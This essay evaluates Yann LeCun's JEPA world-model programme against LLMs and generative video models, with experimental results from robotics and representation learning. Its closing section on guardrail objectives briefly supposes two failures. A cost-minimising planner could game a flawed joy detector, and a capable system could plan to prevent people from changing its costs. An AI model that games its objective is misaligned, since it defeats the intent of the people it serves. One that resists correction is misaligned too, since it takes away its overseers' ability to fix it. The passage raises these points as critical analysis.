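A network's internal activity may contain physical information that its prediction error does not reveal, so other researchers have trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract it. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), the best probe reached 78% on IntPhys 2 with V-JEPA 2 and 76% with VideoMAE, which predicts pixels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found lower scores, between 55% and 68%, and video generators did about as well as networks designed to learn representations. Neither result suggests that LeCun's method learns much more about physics than other methods do.

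Two papers from November 2026 question whether prediction error measures surprise at all. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 made larger errors when the ball stopped, in both settings. Over the hole, this looked like an understanding of gravity, but over the platform it meant that passing through a solid object counted as less surprising than landing on it.

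Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the error rises where the physics is violated. For a model partway through training on video from infants' head cameras, the usual average over the whole picture counted 66 of 150 pairs as correct. In 19 of those 66, the error at the site of the violation fell instead of rising. The two measures agreed much more often by the end of training, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

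The experiment by Garrido and colleagues still shows that a network can learn some regularities about objects from video without anyone programming them in. But it no longer supports the claim that watching video gives a machine a child's understanding of physics, or the claim that LLMs are much further from that understanding.

### Driving and clearing the table

LeCun also cites human skills as evidence. He says in his slides that a teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the dinner table at the first attempt, but no machine can do either. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes an October 2024 lecture in which he was more specific about driving. He said there are no level-5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could.

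That is still true in late 2026, but LeCun's claim that AI cannot drive, made that November, is not true. Waymo, Google's sister company, carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and its cars had covered more than 100 million driverless miles by late 2025. They drive only in areas the company has prepared for, so they count as level 4 automation.

A teenager arrives at the first driving lesson with 17 years' experience of moving about among people and objects, and after 20 hours is still a beginner, much more likely to crash than an experienced driver. LeCun himself credits the earlier experience, arguing that the teenager already has a world model and only has to learn the controls. The comparison therefore shows the value of earlier learning, but not that this learning has to come from a particular kind of network. In February 2026 Waymo announced its own world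 model for simulating rare situations. It is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates video, the approach LeCun advises against.

Household robots are much further behind. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have people remotely operate the robot for chores it could not yet do. LeCun's example of the dinner table has therefore held up better than his example of the pushed table.

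However, many of the most capable robot systems start from language models. Developers take an LLM that accepts images and train it further to output movements, which produces a vision-language-action model. Google built Gemini Robotics this way. The startup Physical Intelligence did the same with π0.5, which in 2025 tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Its training included about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in other homes. When the company left web data out of the training, the robot got worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object.

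According to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), LeCun argued at Davos in January 2026 that these models will not produce a robot that can clear a table either. He may be right, since π0.5 made many mistakes and needed demonstrations that no text could supply. But what it learned from the web helped it in a real kitchen, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are a detour on the way to machines that understand the physical world.

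## What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's alternative starts from a contrast he drew in his debate with Adam Brown between a finite dictionary and the endless variety of video. An LLM's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the number of possible colour video frames of just 256 by 256 pixels is about 473,000 digits long.

The number of possible frames isn't enough to make LeCun's case. There are also astronomically many possible 1,000-token answers, and an LLM can still produce one by choosing one token at a time. A video generator can build up a frame in pieces too. LeCun's better argument is that much of a frame is unpredictable. The Chinese technology site Leiphone (2026), reporting his September keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, gives the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and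 the current frame doesn't contain that information.

A network that minimises its squared error on pixels blurs the details it can't predict. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1). The average squared error of predicting a value p is then ½p² + ½(1 − p)², which is lowest at p = ½. The network therefore predicts grey, even though the pixel will be black or white, and a whole frame of such predictions is blurry. Modern video generators avoid the blur by sampling one possible future, but they still have to fill in every detail of it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) want a model to predict the path of a moving object and ignore details such as every blade of grass in a field.

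### Predicting representations

LeCun's method for this is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a representation of the missing or future input, meaning a list of numbers that may leave out detail. Wollowski illustrates it with a car approaching a fork in the road, where x is the video before the fork and y is the video after it.

1. An encoder turns x into a representation s_x, which might capture the car's position and speed.
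2. An encoder, which may be the same one, turns y into s_y.
3. A predictor takes s_x and guesses s_y. In a world model it also takes an action a. It can take a latent variable z as well, which stands for whatever x does not reveal, such as whether the car goes left or right.
4. The system measures the mismatch, which LeCun calls the energy:

E = ‖Pred(s_x, a, z) − s_y‖

Low energy means that y is a plausible continuation of x. The design handles uncertainty in two ways. The encoder can drop the leaves at the roadside, and the predictor can use different values of z to predict each branch of the fork. But z must hold very little information. If it could hold all of s_y, the predictor could copy s_y from z, and every continuation would have low energy.

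### Collapse

This training has a trivial solution. If the encoder gives every video the same representation c, and the predictor always outputs c, the energy is ‖c − c‖ = 0 for every pair of videos, including one in which the car turns into a giraffe. Researchers call this failure collapse. It can happen because a JEPA's targets are produced by the network itself, so training can make them easier to predict. LLMs don't have this problem because their target, the correct next token, comes from the text, and the network can't change it.

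V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by computing the targets with a second encoder, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues point out in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that the theory behind it is limited.

Another approach is to penalise collapse directly. VICReg, which LeCun published with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce in 2022, requires each number in the representation to vary by a minimum amount across a batch of examples. This rules out an encoder that gives every input the same representation. VICReg also penalises correlations between the numbers, so that the encoder can't meet the first requirement by repeating the same information in many of them.

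LeJEPA, which LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University introduced in 2025, replaces these rules with one. The representations should follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction. Checking this directly is difficult when there are hundreds of dimensions, so the method projects the representations onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, if the projections match in every direction, the whole distribution matches. A constant encoder produces a spike in every direction and gets a large penalty. *LeWorldModel* uses 1,024 random directions, and its whole training objective is

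loss = prediction error + 0.1 × departure from a Gaussian.

A representation can be well spread out and still be useless. In 2022 Vlad Sobal, LeCun and colleagues trained JEPAs on videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. When the noise changed at every step, the JEPAs' representations captured the dot's position at least as well as those of a model trained to reconstruct pixels. When the noise stayed fixed, the representations failed to capture the position, because an unchanging background is even easier to predict than a moving dot.

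### Six modules and a search

LeCun's 2022 position paper puts a world model of this kind inside a complete agent with six modules. If the agent is a household robot that has to carry tea to somebody, the configurator sets up the other modules for that task. The perception module estimates the state of the room from the robot's sensors. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. The cost module gives each state a score, which LeCun likens to discomfort, and short-term memory stores the states and their scores.

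Part of the cost, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost, never changes and plays the role that pain and hunger play in animals. The rest comes from a trainable critic, which learns from the stored records to predict how high the intrinsic cost will be later. The robot can then avoid a bad position.

Planning is a search for the actions that minimise the total predicted cost:

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each s_(t+1) = Pred(s_t, a_t)

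Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* assumes that every module is differentiable, so the system can calculate how a small change in a movement would change the cost. It can then improve a plan by adjusting the movements instead of guessing new ones. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans. Engineers have long controlled machines this way. LeCun, whose contribution is combining the ideas in the paper, says that other people had already proposed almost all of them.

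Because this search is slow, the proposed system also has a fast mode, in which a separate network learns to imitate the planner's choices and picks actions directly from what the robot perceives. LeCun calls systems that choose actions by minimising predefined objective functions "objective-driven AI".

### Planning a trip to Paris

Searching movement by movement becomes hopeless on longer tasks. With ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible 20-step plans. LeCun's usual example, which he gave on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. At the top level, the objective is to reduce his distance from Paris, and the plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the next level down, where the plan is to go out to the street and hail a taxi. Reaching the street means standing up and leaving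 the building, and so on down to individual muscle movements. Nobody could plan the whole trip at that level in advance, if only because the traveller doesn't yet know where the taxi will stop.

In the 2022 design, a stack of JEPAs would supply these levels. A higher JEPA takes as input the representations of the one below and discards more detail, which should let it predict further ahead. Actions chosen at the higher level become subgoals for the lower one. Wollowski notes that uncertainty makes planning harder, because if the latent variable can take k values at each step, there are k^t possible futures after t steps, and the planner has to prune them. LeCun acknowledged to Fridman that nobody yet knew how to get a system to learn the right levels for itself.

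### V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel

V-JEPA 2 tests one level of this design on real robots. Assran and colleagues froze their billion-parameter video encoder and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. The videos included failed attempts and had no labels for the task the arm was meant to perform.

The team then ran the model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, giving it each goal as a photograph. To choose a movement, the planner sampled 800 candidates and kept those whose predicted results had representations closest to that of the photograph. It then sampled more like them and repeated this for ten rounds. The team compared the model with Octo, which learns by imitating demonstrations, and ran each task ten times in each lab.

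| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo's initial training used more than a million recorded robot trajectories, compared with 23,000 for V-JEPA 2's predictor.

The comparison with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, is more directly relevant to LeCun's argument about pixels. Planning each movement took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, even though Cosmos evaluated only a tenth as many candidates. V-JEPA 2 was therefore about 150 times faster per candidate. In the lab where the team compared the two, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task. These results are good evidence that predicting representations makes planning faster, but weaker evidence about which approach makes better robots,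 because the team was adapting Nvidia's model to a job that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried it on. They also did not test the strongest robot models of 2025, such as π0.5.

The photographs also provided much of the plan. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three in order, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of movements. LeCun's traveller would have similar help if given pictures of the taxi, the airport and the plane.

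Assran and colleagues also report that errors accumulate when the model predicts many steps ahead, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. LeCun's objection that errors accumulate in LLMs therefore applies to his own world model too. The robot avoids this problem by making one movement, looking at the result and planning again, much as Claude avoided it by checking each step of a proof in Lean.

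LeWorldModel is a much smaller system that learns its encoder and predictor together. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks, including pushing a block into position and moving a cube with a robot arm. LeWorldModel made a full plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a world model built on a large pretrained vision encoder. It did better than DINO-WM at pushing the block and slightly worse at moving the cube.

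Compared with its rivals, it did worst on the easiest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian rule caused this, because it forces the encoder to spread a very simple world over many dimensions. Neither system has planned anything like the trip to Paris. Maes and colleagues say that planning is still limited to short horizons and that longer tasks will need a hierarchy of models.

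### A small text model against large LLMs

In late October 2026, LeCun and Balestriero applied the method to language. Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* that an AI influencer responded to the result by announcing that LeCun had been right.

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images. Each image had the caption from its web page and two descriptions written by a captioning model. The encoder learned to give similar representations to different descriptions of the same image, without access to the images.

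They then tested whether the encoder groups things the same way as DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. For each of 1,024 captioned images, they found the ten captions the text model placed nearest to the image's caption, and the ten images DINOv2 placed nearest to the image. The score is the share of items that appear on both lists, which would be about 1% by chance. The small encoder scored 18.4%. Qwen2.5-72B, an LLM about 660 times larger, scored 15.4%, and Llama-3-70B scored 15.1%. The same small network scored 11.1% when trained to predict the next token of the same texts.

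The paper offers a mathematical explanation. In an idealised setting, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, if each training pair is two observations of the same scene. Two captions of the same photograph describe its content in different words, so the encoder learns to ignore the wording. An LLM learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and a style as well as a subject.

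The lead over the large LLMs is less secure than the headline result. One of the four training runs used a different setting and scored only 12.1%, though the four still averaged 16.8%. More importantly, the captioning model generated its descriptions from the images, so they carried visual information into the text. In a smaller experiment, replacing these descriptions with paraphrases of the web captions cut the score from 10.7% to 6.0%. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their comparison with large LLMs relies on the descriptions. The comparison with next-token prediction is the stronger result because both methods were trained on identical texts.

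Agreement with a vision model is also a narrow measure. It can be useful. When Balestriero and LeCun matched text to images without paired examples, their encoder helped to put the correct label among the top five for 64% of pictures in a 100-category test, compared with 48% for an 8-billion-parameter LLM. But the encoder cannot answer a question or write a proof. An LLM also has to represent tax law, negation and computer code, which no photograph shows, so a better LLM need not organise text the way DINOv2 organises pictures. The researchers got their best captions by adding a small Qwen language model to produce the words.

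The study also doesn't test LeCun's proposal for planning. Its JEPA has no actions and no learned predictor, and the paper says its theory doesn't cover world models that have them. Both authors list AMI Labs as an affiliation and have released their code and a live demo, so the study is part of the startup's public technical work. It is far from the models of factories and engines that LeCun talked about when he left Meta.

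### The case for generating the world

LeCun ended his ECCV keynote by telling researchers to give up on generative models, but most of the field works on them. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 200 works on world models, 163 of which built a system. Of those, 100 used diffusion or autoregressive generation, the main methods behind video generators, and only five used a JEPA. The review concentrates on generative models, so it exaggerates the imbalance, but these systems work better than LeCun's argument suggests. Wang and colleagues conclude that they can already replace traditional simulators for interaction and control in some settings.

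The same review supports some of his criticism. In generated worlds, objects appear or vanish without cause, and the same action can have different results at different times. Only six of the 163 systems let a user query an object's state or physical properties while the system is running, and a planner needs this information more than attractive pictures.

The choice is also less stark than LeCun makes it, because a system can evidently plan in an abstract space and still be trained to reconstruct pixels. The Dreamer systems, which date from 2020, predict forward in a compact representation, as he recommends, but they also learn to reconstruct images from it. Wang and colleagues report that DreamerV3 trained reliably in more than 150 environments without retuning.

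Eric Xing, a computer scientist who heads a university in Abu Dhabi, makes a similar argument with three co-authors in *Critiques of World Models* (2025). They object that a JEPA's error compares one of the network's outputs with another, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean the model has captured the world. They would also have the model reconstruct its observations, to tie it to the data. VICReg and LeJEPA answer only the part of the objection that concerns a constant encoder. In the experiment with the dot and the fixed background, the representations were spread out but still missed the dot, which was the only thing that mattered.

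Xing and his co-authors also think that searching for a plan before every action takes too much computation, and would instead use the world model to train an agent in advance. LeWorldModel can plan in under a second, which weakens this objection for simple tasks. For longer tasks, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) still lists hierarchical reasoning and long-horizon planning among the field's major unsolved problems, which LeCun's rivals also face.

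### Guardrail objectives

LeCun claims that objective-driven AI would also be safer by design. An LLM's good behaviour comes from its training, and an unusual prompt can bypass that training. An objective-driven system would check every plan against guardrail objectives, which stay fixed whatever the user asks for. One of his examples is an objective that stops a robot from waving its arm while holding a knife near people. He expects engineers to improve these guardrails gradually, as they did jet engine safety.

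This would be an advantage for rules that engineers can state precisely. A speed limit near people is easy to write down, and a planner can discard any movement that breaks it. V-JEPA 2's planner already had a similar limit of about 13 centimetres per movement, though the team added it because larger movements were rare in the training data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the 2022 paper in 2023. He accepted that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if somebody solved the hard technical problem of how to write the intrinsic cost, which the paper leaves open. For example, to motivate empathy, LeCun proposes a low cost when the robot perceives joy in nearby humans. Somebody would have to write a function that finds joy in the world model's representations, which are unlabelled lists of numbers. A trained joy detector would make mistakes, and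 a planner that searches for the lowest cost would tend to find them. It might choose a plan that makes people smile for the camera over one that makes them happy.

The jet engine comparison is reasonable for a kitchen robot, where a bad guardrail leads to some broken dishes and engineers can then correct the guardrail. It is much less reassuring for the human-level systems LeCun hopes to build. A system that can predict how people will react can also predict that they will try to change its costs, and unless those costs are right, it may plan to prevent the change. LeCun's design gives engineers a definite place to put the rules, but he has not shown how to write the most important ones.
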